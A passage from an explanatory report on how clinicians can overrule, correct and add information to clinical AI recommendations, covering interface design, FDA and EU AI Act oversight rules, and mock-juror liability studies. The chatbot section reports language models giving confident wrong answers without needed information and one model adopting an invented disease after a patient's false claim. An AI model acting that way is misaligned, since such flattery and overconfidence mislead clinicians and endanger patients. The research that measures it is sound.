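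Preferences about wording are no more reliable. The clinicians in Bristol thought colleagues would accept advice more readily if it was worded as "options available to you" rather than "you should do this". But in the later experiment with 228 critical care physicians, less prescriptive advice led to worse choices than plain recommendations did.

Clinicians may also be wrong about how they would check an AI recommendation. The cardiologists expected to investigate further when AI contradicted them, but the doctors on the simulated ward did not look back at the chart or monitor when a recommendation was dangerous.

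People may not notice that a system has influenced them. In one case in the 2026 think-aloud study, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. With so few physicians in the comparison group, the gap could be due to chance, but interviews alone could not have revealed it. In other cases, physicians agreed with the AI's information but denied that it had affected their decision, and the researchers had no way to check.

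Many interviewees were also predicting how they would behave in situations they had never faced. Eighteen of Cooper and colleagues' 20 participants had little or no experience of AI in health care. Rahman and colleagues showed participants two explanations for the same alert that emphasised different factors, and they were not very concerned as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert in the study was accurate, so no participant had to decide what to do about a wrong one. Their tolerance is reasonable for an alert that only sends someone to look at the patient, because the visit can reveal the mistake. It would be riskier for advice about which drug to give. One clinician in Jordan made a similar point, saying that prescribing closes the conversation that flagging creates.

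## Interfaces for overruling, correcting and adding information

A clinician who disagrees with a recommendation can do only what the software and the hospital's rules allow. Users may be able to reject the output, correct or add an input and see a new output, or change how the system treats later cases. A product can offer any of these without the others.

Suppose Maria, who is 58, comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's software calculates her HEART score, which gives up to two points each for her description of the pain, her heart tracing, her age, her risk factors and her troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk, and 7 or more high risk. Her doctor sees this screen:

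| Input | Value | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | Today | Recorded |
| Description of the pain | Slightly suspicious | Today | Recorded |
| Heart tracing | Normal | Today | Recorded |
| High blood pressure | Yes | 2024 | Recorded |
| Smoking | No | 2019 | Recorded |
| Cholesterol | Normal | None | Estimated from age and sex |
| Troponin | No result | None | Missing, treated as normal |

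Maria gets one point for her age and one for her risk factors, because one or two risk factors earn one point and three or more earn two. Her total is 2, so the software recommends sending her home.

The doctor then learns that Maria started smoking again last year, and finds that her blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other, which can mean a tear in the body's main artery. The doctor can correct the smoking entry. But the score has no field for a difference between the arms, so the doctor can only act on that fact by rejecting the recommendation and ordering a scan. If many patients' smoking entries are years old, the hospital could also change the software to treat old entries as unknown.

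### Rejecting a recommendation

Some organisations require approval for an override, as the Allegheny hotline did when workers wanted to screen out a referral with the mandatory label. This lets a second person stop a bad override, but it also discourages good ones. A doctor who needs ten minutes to find a senior colleague may drop an objection that is correct but hard to prove. The senior colleague also needs the private information to judge the objection, so they would have to measure the blood pressure in both of Maria's arms instead of just rereading her chart.

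Approval therefore makes most sense where a wrong override would do more harm than a wrong acceptance. Keeping Maria for an unnecessary scan wastes some money and a few hours, but sending home a patient whom the software rates as high-risk could be fatal.

Designers can use the same comparison to decide what the software does when nobody responds. If it discharges patients unless a doctor objects within 15 minutes, a busy doctor's silence counts as agreement. Waiting for a doctor to confirm the discharge keeps a bed occupied longer, but it leaves time for someone to notice the missing fact.

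Hospitals could also learn more from the menus on which doctors give a reason for an override. "Will monitor", a common choice for medication alerts, doesn't show what the software got wrong. With a better menu, doctors would choose whether the software lacks a fact, has a wrong value or handles a correct value badly. Staff can fix a wrong value in the record at once, while reports of the other two problems should go to the developers. In an emergency, doctors should give the reason after making the decision so that the menu doesn't delay treatment.

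### Limits on adjusting the output

When the output is a number, users can change it without rejecting it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether this makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test. A statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to choose at the start whether to use the model's forecasts or only their own.

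Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. This rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both groups made smaller errors than the group that could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

In a second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, the size of the permitted change hardly affected whether participants chose the model. When they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, as did 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they could not adjust the forecasts. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose the model again.

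These participants saw only the nine facts about each student that the model also had, so a tight limit on adjustments rarely stopped them from making a valuable correction. In the demand experiment, however, the algorithm's forecast for one product was 75 units too low, and a participant who could move it by only 10 units would still have missed by 65. In the company forecasts that Fildes and colleagues studied, large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm, so a limit on size would have blocked the more useful adjustments. A two-percentile limit may let people feel in control, but it doesn't let them correct a serious mistake.

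A limit on the number of overrides suits rare but decisive facts better, and in the first experiment it was almost as popular as a limit on their size. But exceptions can come in clusters. If a faulty machine sends the software wrong readings all morning, the doctors may run out of overrides by lunchtime.

The reverse arrangement lets a person set limits on the algorithm. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, give the example of a petrol station whose software recommends a price of $5.10 a gallon. The manager, who knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, allows no price above $5.00. The final price is the lower of the software's price and the manager's cap.

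Chen and colleagues show mathematically that such a cap usually provides no benefit if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the manager's knowledge does not. The algorithm's price approaches the best one, while the cap stays as rough as it was. They identify three exceptions, in which the algorithm lacks relevant knowledge such as a competitor's price, assumes the wrong kind of relationship between price and demand, or learns from data with errors in it. Private information falls under the first exception, because more data of the same kind would not include the price at the station around the corner.

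A hospital could set a similar limit by preventing the software from rating a patient with chest pain as low-risk before the troponin result arrives. This would protect Maria from one foreseeable gap. But nobody can write a rule for every fact the software might lack, so doctors still need the power to reject individual recommendations.

### Showing which values are missing or estimated

Reiter called for explanations to show where poor or incomplete data affect a system's output. The date and status columns on Maria's screen do this. Without them, "Smoking: no" and "Cholesterol: normal" would look like current facts, and the doctor would have less reason to ask about either.

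The screen would be even more useful if it showed whether a missing value could change the recommendation. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a way to do this. A language model reads the clinical note and marks each input as present, absent or unknown, quoting the words that support its reading. Ordinary code then discards any claim whose quotation is not in the note and calculates every score that is still possible.

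Maria's troponin result could add up to two points, so her score is between 2 and 4. That could mean low or moderate risk, so the software should ask for the test. At first it has no reason to ask about cholesterol, because high cholesterol would be only her second risk factor and would not add a point. Once the doctor corrects the smoking entry, high cholesterol would be her third risk factor and would add one point, so her score could be from 2 to 5. If the troponin result is then normal, her score is 2 or 3. Either means low risk, so cholesterol no longer affects the recommendation.

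Vera Zúñiga tested the method on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, using six medical scores and a simulated clinician who answered the questions.

| How the software handled missing values | Patients in the right risk category | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for every missing value | 99.4% | 1.78 |
| Asked only for values that could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 |
| Treated missing values as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 |

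Treating missing values as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. This percentage is not an estimate for a real emergency department, because Vera Zúñiga chose the cases so that half of the notes left the category undecided. Such gaps are common in real notes, though. Of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's category, and for the HEART score only 13% did.

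The method covers only the inputs that the score uses. After a normal troponin result, the software could truthfully report that no other input to the score would change Maria's category. A doctor in a hurry might conclude that nothing else matters, even though the difference between her arms still does. The message should therefore refer specifically to this score's inputs, with a list of them next to it.

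### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

Even when the software has no input field for a fact, it can still ask the user how much difference the fact makes. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compared asking the user for a complete forecast with asking how far the software should adjust its own forecast to account for information only the user has.

Suppose software predicts from the record that an operation will take 120 minutes, and the surgeon knows about scar tissue that will add around 30. To give a complete forecast, the surgeon has to weigh all the recorded facts again as well as the scar tissue, and might say 135 minutes one day and 165 on another. To give an adjustment, the surgeon has to judge only the scar tissue. If the software weighs the recorded facts correctly, it receives

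complete forecast − software's forecast = effect of private facts + slips on recorded facts + slips on private facts

adjustment = effect of private facts + slips on private facts

Suppose private facts typically change the duration by 20 minutes, and the surgeon's slips are typically 15 minutes on recorded facts and 5 on private ones. If the slips are independent and the software gives each answer the best possible weight, the typical error is about 12 minutes with complete forecasts and 5 with adjustments. If the surgeon's slips on private facts are also typically 15 minutes, the errors are about 15 and 12 minutes, so the advantage of adjustments is much smaller.

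*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves the same pattern more generally. The advantage of asking for an adjustment grows as people become less consistent about recorded facts, shrinks as they become less consistent about private ones, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. Doctors seem able to improve forecasts of this kind. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019) used one hospital's data to predict how long operations would take, and found that models combining doctors' forecasts with the data did best.

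The adjustment box should be next to the list of inputs, to help the surgeon check whether the software has already allowed for scar tissue before adding time for it. If the software has a field for the fact, it is better to correct the input, because the user doesn't have to work out its effect. Maria's doctor can change the smoking entry without knowing how many points it is worth.

### Changing how the system treats later cases

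Recommender systems have gone furthest in letting users change future output. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) presents one that describes a person's taste in plain sentences, for example that the person dislikes adventure films unless they are also thrillers. Each sentence corresponds to a number the system uses. The basic preference for a tag such as "violent" is the average of the person's ratings for films with that tag, on a scale from −1 to 1.

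Someone who has rated three violent films at 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2 has an average preference of 0.4 for violence. If they no longer like violent films, they can change this value to −1 or delete it, and the recommendations change immediately. In most recommender systems, they would have to find and re-rate many old films. Balog and colleagues found that their system performed about as well as conventional ones in a standard test, so making the profile editable reduced accuracy very little.

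Users may understand why a system recommended something and still not know how to correct it. *Enhancing Explainability and Scrutability of Recommender Systems* (Ghazimatin, 2023) describes someone who keeps getting action films and learns that this is because they watched other action films. The explanation may be true, but it doesn't tell them how to make the recommendations stop. One of Ghazimatin's methods, PRINCE, finds the smallest set of a user's past actions whose removal would change the top recommendation. Another, ELIXIR, asks for feedback on what a recommended film has in common with films the person liked before. Someone who likes Brad Pitt but hates violence can approve of what *Fight Club* shares with *Seven Years in Tibet* and disapprove of what it shares with *Pulp Fiction*. In a user study, this feedback improved later film and book recommendations significantly more than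 ratings of whole items did.

Ghazimatin also warns that explanations produced separately from the recommender can mislead people who use them to change its behaviour. If a film's violence was not the reason a system recommended it, telling the system to avoid violence may not remove similar films. Faithful explanations therefore matter for correcting later recommendations as well as for catching a mistake in the current one.

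A bad edit to a film profile affects only the person who made it, but a doctor who changes how hospital software treats smoking also affects other doctors' patients. If the doctor bases the change on one memorable exception, the software could repeat the mistake hundreds of times. Hospitals should therefore let doctors propose such changes but test them on past cases before adopting them. They should also be wary of software that learns automatically from overrides, because it would learn from doctors' mistakes as well as from information only the doctors have.

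### Choosing when to advise and what to highlight

Interfaces also affect scrutability through the advice they withhold. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that gives advice only when the advice seems likely to help. In an online experiment, 1,096 people each assessed 50 defendants, estimating the chance that each defendant would break the terms of their pretrial release. In the selective version, participants made their own estimate first, and the system then showed them the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases.

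With selective advice, participants' estimates were off by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 42 when they always received advice and 44 when they never did. Participants also paid more attention to advice when it was rare. They moved 81% of the way to the algorithm's estimate with selective advice, but only 32% with constant advice. (A separate group who received advice at random moments also followed it more when they happened to get less of it.)

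Constant advice also seems to have taught people to imitate the algorithm. Participants without advice estimated zero risk in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who always saw advice almost stopped giving this answer, which the algorithm never gave. Those who saw selective advice still gave it in 11% of cases. People who have learned to answer like the algorithm may stop looking for information it lacks.

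When any estimate above 30% counted as high-risk, participants with selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for those with constant advice, although they also raised fewer false alarms. Participants knew almost nothing that the algorithm didn't, so the experiment could not show how the selective system handles private information, which it might handle badly. If the software puts a patient's risk at 10% and a nurse who has seen grey skin says 40%, a system trained on people without private information may treat the gap as human error and show the nurse the 10% estimate.

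In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested a case where the person and the algorithm each had information the other lacked. In the experiment, 1,083 people made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

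One version of the algorithm recommended hiring applicants of a personality type if at least half of them were good. This is the best rule if people follow every recommendation. Another version left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway. Only the first version recommended hiring type E applicants, because fewer than half of those who weren't engineers were good.

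| Advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | Not applicable |
| Best rule if people always follow it | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Rule that leaves the engineers to the participant | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Participants did better with the second rule even though they overrode it more often. The rule left the easy cases to them and helped with the ones they found uncertain. But such a rule works only if the designer knows what users know and can count on them to use that knowledge. Participants also had a chart showing how role and personality type determined who was good, and no hospital could provide a chart like that. On a ward, software of this kind would leave patients with obvious bedside signs to the nurse and concentrate on the rest, which would be dangerous on a night when nobody has time to look at the patients.

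McLaughlin and Spiess also tested versions that made no recommendation for some personality types, so participants had to decide those cases themselves. With these versions, participants made the correct decision 78.8% and 80.1% of the time. Withholding a recommendation can protect the use of information that only the user has, but users have to know that the decision is theirs. Otherwise they may take the missing recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong.

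A system can also highlight facts without recommending anything. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) used data on 1,521 homes to simulate a reader who estimates a home's price and other characteristics from a few highlighted facts. Showing the same ten facts for every home reduced the error to 39% of its level with no facts, and choosing ten facts to suit each home reduced it to 16%. Showing all 43 available facts was worse than showing the tailored ten, reducing the error to only 24%.

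The study had no human participants. Its algorithm also had access to each home's market value and chose facts partly by how close they would bring the reader to that value, which helps explain how ten facts could beat all 43. The algorithm would lack this advantage in practice, as in Maria's case, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

Highlighting also makes omissions harder to notice. Guo and Spiess distinguish readers who consider why the system chose certain facts from those who take the facts at face value and make their best guess about the rest. If Maria's screen highlighted only her age and blood pressure, a doctor who took those facts at face value might assume that her troponin was normal. Highlighting facts within the complete list would be safer, because the doctor could see both the highlighted facts and what is missing.

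### Correcting a system in conversation

Chatbot users can type in information that a form has no field for, but they don't always know what is worth mentioning. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, describes someone who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. A good system would have asked for this kind of context before answering.

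*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether language models ask for more information when they need it. The models were given each of 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, which made 200 situations. They could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician, and the prompt did not indicate how much evidence was missing. Versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence revealed, Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%.

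Yang and Wu also found that Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the fact it had asked for, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen fact. That difference could be due to chance, and the chosen facts did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. New information may therefore make a model more likely to give a definite answer without making it more accurate, so a firmer answer does not prove that the model has used the user's information well.

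Stronger models can ask good questions when the task is well defined. In Vera Zúñiga's study, Claude Opus 5.5 read the notes, asked its own questions and put 99.6% of patients in the right category, although 9.5% of its questions could not have affected the result. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the model's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87% for the method that left the decisions to code. The model also answered too early in 2.7% of cases, which the code never did.

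Models sometimes give confident answers when they lack information they need. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the correct answer or necessary context from 100 multiple-choice medical questions and added an option saying that it was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 chose that option for 80 to 82 of the questions and gave a confident wrong answer to the rest. In a clinic nobody provides such an option, and the patient may not volunteer the missing fact. *KlinikeBench* (2026) is closer to this situation because its 333 clinician-written tasks require a model to obtain the history from a simulated patient.

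The opposite danger is that a model accepts a false correction. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests how models respond to patients' mistaken beliefs about their diagnosis. In one example, Gemma-3-27B first ranked the correct diagnosis highest, but replaced it with an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome", within one turn of the patient mentioning it. This single example does not show how often that happens. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model answers a medical question, a user objects with a false claim, and an evaluator checks whether the model's second answer adopts the claim.

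A scrutable chatbot has to accept true corrections and resist false ones, so researchers need to test both in the same system. A model that agrees with everything would get a perfect score on true corrections alone, and a model that never changes its mind would get one on false corrections alone. Treating observations differently from conclusions could help. If Maria's doctor types that her blood pressure is lower in one arm, the system should record this as a new fact, name its source and reconsider the diagnosis. If the doctor types that Maria is only anxious, the system should ask what that judgment is based on before removing anything from its list of possible causes.

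## Legal duties to allow overrides and the liability for making them

The law partly determines whether Maria's doctor can see the software's inputs and overrule its advice. US law rewards some developers for letting doctors check a recommendation, and EU law will require many developers to let people overrule the software. But neither rule protects a doctor who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that such a doctor may get more blame than one who made the same mistake without AI.

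### The US test for exempt software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created one for clinical decision support. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and support a professional's decision. Its developer must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

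The FDA explains how it applies this test in guidance that does not bind developers. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026, and makes a minor correction to the January 6 version. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that developers identify the required inputs and explain how to obtain them and why they are relevant. Developers should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in testing. For each patient, the software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

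One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It passes the test partly because it reports whether any expected information was missing from the record. Another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases. Among other problems, doctors cannot tell what it takes from the patient's record or which variables most influenced its recommendations.

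Following this advice would produce much of Maria's screen. Her doctor could see that the troponin result was missing and that the score had no field for a difference in blood pressure between Maria's arms. But the doctor would have to think of that difference first, because the FDA does not ask developers to list relevant facts that the software ignores. The guidance recommends inputs that "do not omit material information", but no developer can anticipate everything that will matter for a given patient.

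The test also depends on what the developer intends rather than what doctors do. The FDA notes only that developers may sometimes need to test usability. A product could therefore qualify even if busy doctors never opened its list of inputs.

Software for urgent decisions cannot be exempt, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the recommendation and are more prone to automation bias under pressure. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can be exempt, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined the cutoff between the two. Software that warns of deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings is clearly a device, so the nurse's software would probably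 be one too.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it falls under the FDA's rules for devices, which can require a review of its safety and effectiveness. The review can establish average accuracy, but an accurate average can hide a missing fact, as with the 150 grey patients. Urgent software therefore needs a clear list of inputs at least as much as exempt software does.

Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption either. The test relies on a professional to do the checking, although the patient may be the only person who knows that an entry is wrong.

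### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

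Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, especially when a system makes recommendations for people to act on. This awareness may prompt a doctor to check a recommendation again, but it doesn't give the doctor the missing information or the time to find it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This could give nurses the power to act when they notice facts missing from the system. However, a hospital could assign oversight to a senior doctor who rarely sees the patients, because Article 26 does not require overseers to have information the system lacks.

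The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives August 2, 2028, as the date for AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so some hospitals may for years use software that Article 14 does not cover.

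The rules for medical AI may also change before 2028. Most AI medical devices would have to meet both the device regulations and the AI Act, and manufacturers criticise this as duplication, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. A separate proposal would exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk duties unless the European Commission specifically applied some of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed a similar change, arguing that hospitals already use these systems and that patients should not have to wait for equivalent safeguards in device law. The European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device regulations, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*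 (2026).

### What patients can find out

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms their interests. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device is not on the list, so a patient whose doctor uses such a device to interpret a scan has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

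The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets patients request a copy of their personal data and have it corrected or completed, so Maria could get her smoking entry changed. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means, but this is less useful to patients because a doctor usually makes the final decision.

That limit may be less firm than it looks. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, patients might have a stronger claim to an explanation in a hospital where doctors almost always follow the software.

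Neither law expressly requires anyone to tell patients which relevant facts the software lacked. Patients who take a herbal remedy, like those the pharmacist in Jordan described, may not mention it unless they learn that the software has no record of it.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor with full legal power to override an AI recommendation may still worry about being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes research into this risk by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. Their main experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, recruited 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

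Participants acted as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In one version there was no AI, in others the AI had also missed the problem, and in others the AI had found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, more than when the AI had missed it.

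The experiment measured blame only for mistaken overrides, because the radiologist was wrong in every version. It did not test whether jurors are more forgiving when a doctor had a good reason to disagree with the AI, such as a fact the AI lacked. Participants read a short description, which is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses.

Another experiment separates the effect of disagreeing with AI from the effect of choosing an unusual treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor who had treated a woman with ovarian cancer. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The doctor gave either a standard or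 a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the AI had recommended either the same dose or the other one, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
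| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In Tacconelli and colleagues' study, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the AI's advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found the same pattern in an earlier US experiment. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI.

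Comparing doctors who gave the same dose reveals more about overrides. Among US adults, disagreeing with the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians penalised disagreement clearly only when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose, and German adults only when the doctor gave the standard one. The average ratings were all above the midpoint of the scale, so the penalty for disagreement was modest. As in Bernstein's experiment, the researchers did not vary whether the doctor knew something that the AI did not.

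Some doctors worry about this penalty. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. The survey did not measure whether these concerns changed their diagnoses.

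### How a recommendation changes the user's incentives

McLaughlin and Spiess analysed this problem mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a recommendation affects both what people believe about a case and how much they stand to lose by departing from that advice. Institutions may add to that loss, for example by auditing departures, or people may feel losses more strongly when they have departed from a default. Either way, people follow the recommendation more often than they should.

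The hospital example shows how this can happen. The nurse's 20% threshold weighs 4 units of good from a needed treatment against 1 unit of harm from a needless one. Suppose that giving a needless treatment against the software's advice also costs the nurse 3 units, because it leads to a complaint or an inquiry. The nurse will then treat only if

4 × risk > (1 + 3) × (1 − risk)

which means a risk above 50%. The grey patient with a 40% risk goes untreated, even though the nurse has noticed the sign, realised that the software missed it and estimated the risk correctly. A better explanation would not help, because the nurse already understands the mistake.

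The opposite can happen when the software recommends treatment. If the nurse loses an extra 3 units by wrongly withholding it, the treatment threshold falls from 20% to 12.5%. Patients with a risk between those figures then receive treatment that does them more harm than good on average.

### Whether the right to override still means much

A penalty for mistaken overrides can be useful, because fear of blame may stop doctors from acting on weak hunches. The penalty will probably deter well-founded overrides less, because they are less likely to harm anyone.

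Suppose a radiologist rejects 100 AI warnings on a general impression and misses five brain bleeds. If all five led to trials and juries decided as the mock jurors did, the radiologist would lose an average of 3.6 trials, compared with 2.8 for the same mistakes without AI. If better information about the patients reduced the misses from five to one, the expected losses would fall to 0.7, so good private information still lowers the legal risk.

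But the radiologist could lower that risk further by accepting every warning and ordering more tests. Unnecessary tests rarely lead to lawsuits as serious as those over a missed bleed, and the patient bears most of the cost and anxiety. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. The legal risk of an override depends on whether it adds or removes a precaution. Maria's doctor risks little by ordering a scan after the software recommends sending her home. A doctor who dismisses an allergy alert because the patient says the reaction was only an upset stomach takes a greater legal risk, even if that information is just as good.

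The right to override is still worth having, because without it neither doctor could act on what they know. But it protects patients much better when the software has missed a danger than when it has raised a false alarm.

### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to tell jurors how often the AI is wrong. In the brain bleed experiment, when the AI had also missed the bleed, about a third of participants who were told how often its negative results were wrong sided with the patient, compared with half of those who were not told. Hearing error rates also reduced blame when the AI had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. However, an average error rate doesn't show whether the AI lacked an important fact about this patient, and a very low rate could make the doctor look worse.

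Radiologists may also face less liability for overriding an AI if they read the scan both before and after seeing its result. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 282 participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The radiologist read a scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result, and missed the bleed in both versions. AJMC (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment without AI, so a second reading may remove most of the added liability risk from disagreeing with the AI.

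Reading first without AI could also preserve the doctor's independent judgment, but it takes time. The experiment measured only blame, so it does not show that two readings catch more bleeds. A hospital could adopt the procedure to protect itself in court while giving doctors too little time to read each scan properly twice.

Doctors can also record the fact behind an override at the time. A note that Maria's blood pressure differs between her arms would show a later expert or jury what information the software lacked. None of these experiments tested such notes. Notes would probably help less with impressions that are hard to put into words, and a vague note might look like an excuse.

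McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding some recommendations, which removes the default that discourages disagreement. But if a hospital withholds advice that might have prevented a mistake, a lawyer could later ask why it hid a warning from the doctor.

The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, Bettelheim reports. This would address an imbalance, since Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. But a shield that covered only harm caused by AI would protect doctors who followed bad advice but not those who wrongly rejected good advice, which could make following the software even safer for doctors than overruling it. A shield that covered both would remove this difference but weaken doctors' incentive to check recommendations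 carefully.

The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Insurance would make injured patients more likely to get compensation from the company when its product was at fault. Disclosure would help doctors notice missing information and justify an override. It could also help the company defend itself. If the company had disclosed that its software has no field for blood pressure in each arm, it could argue that the doctor should have checked.
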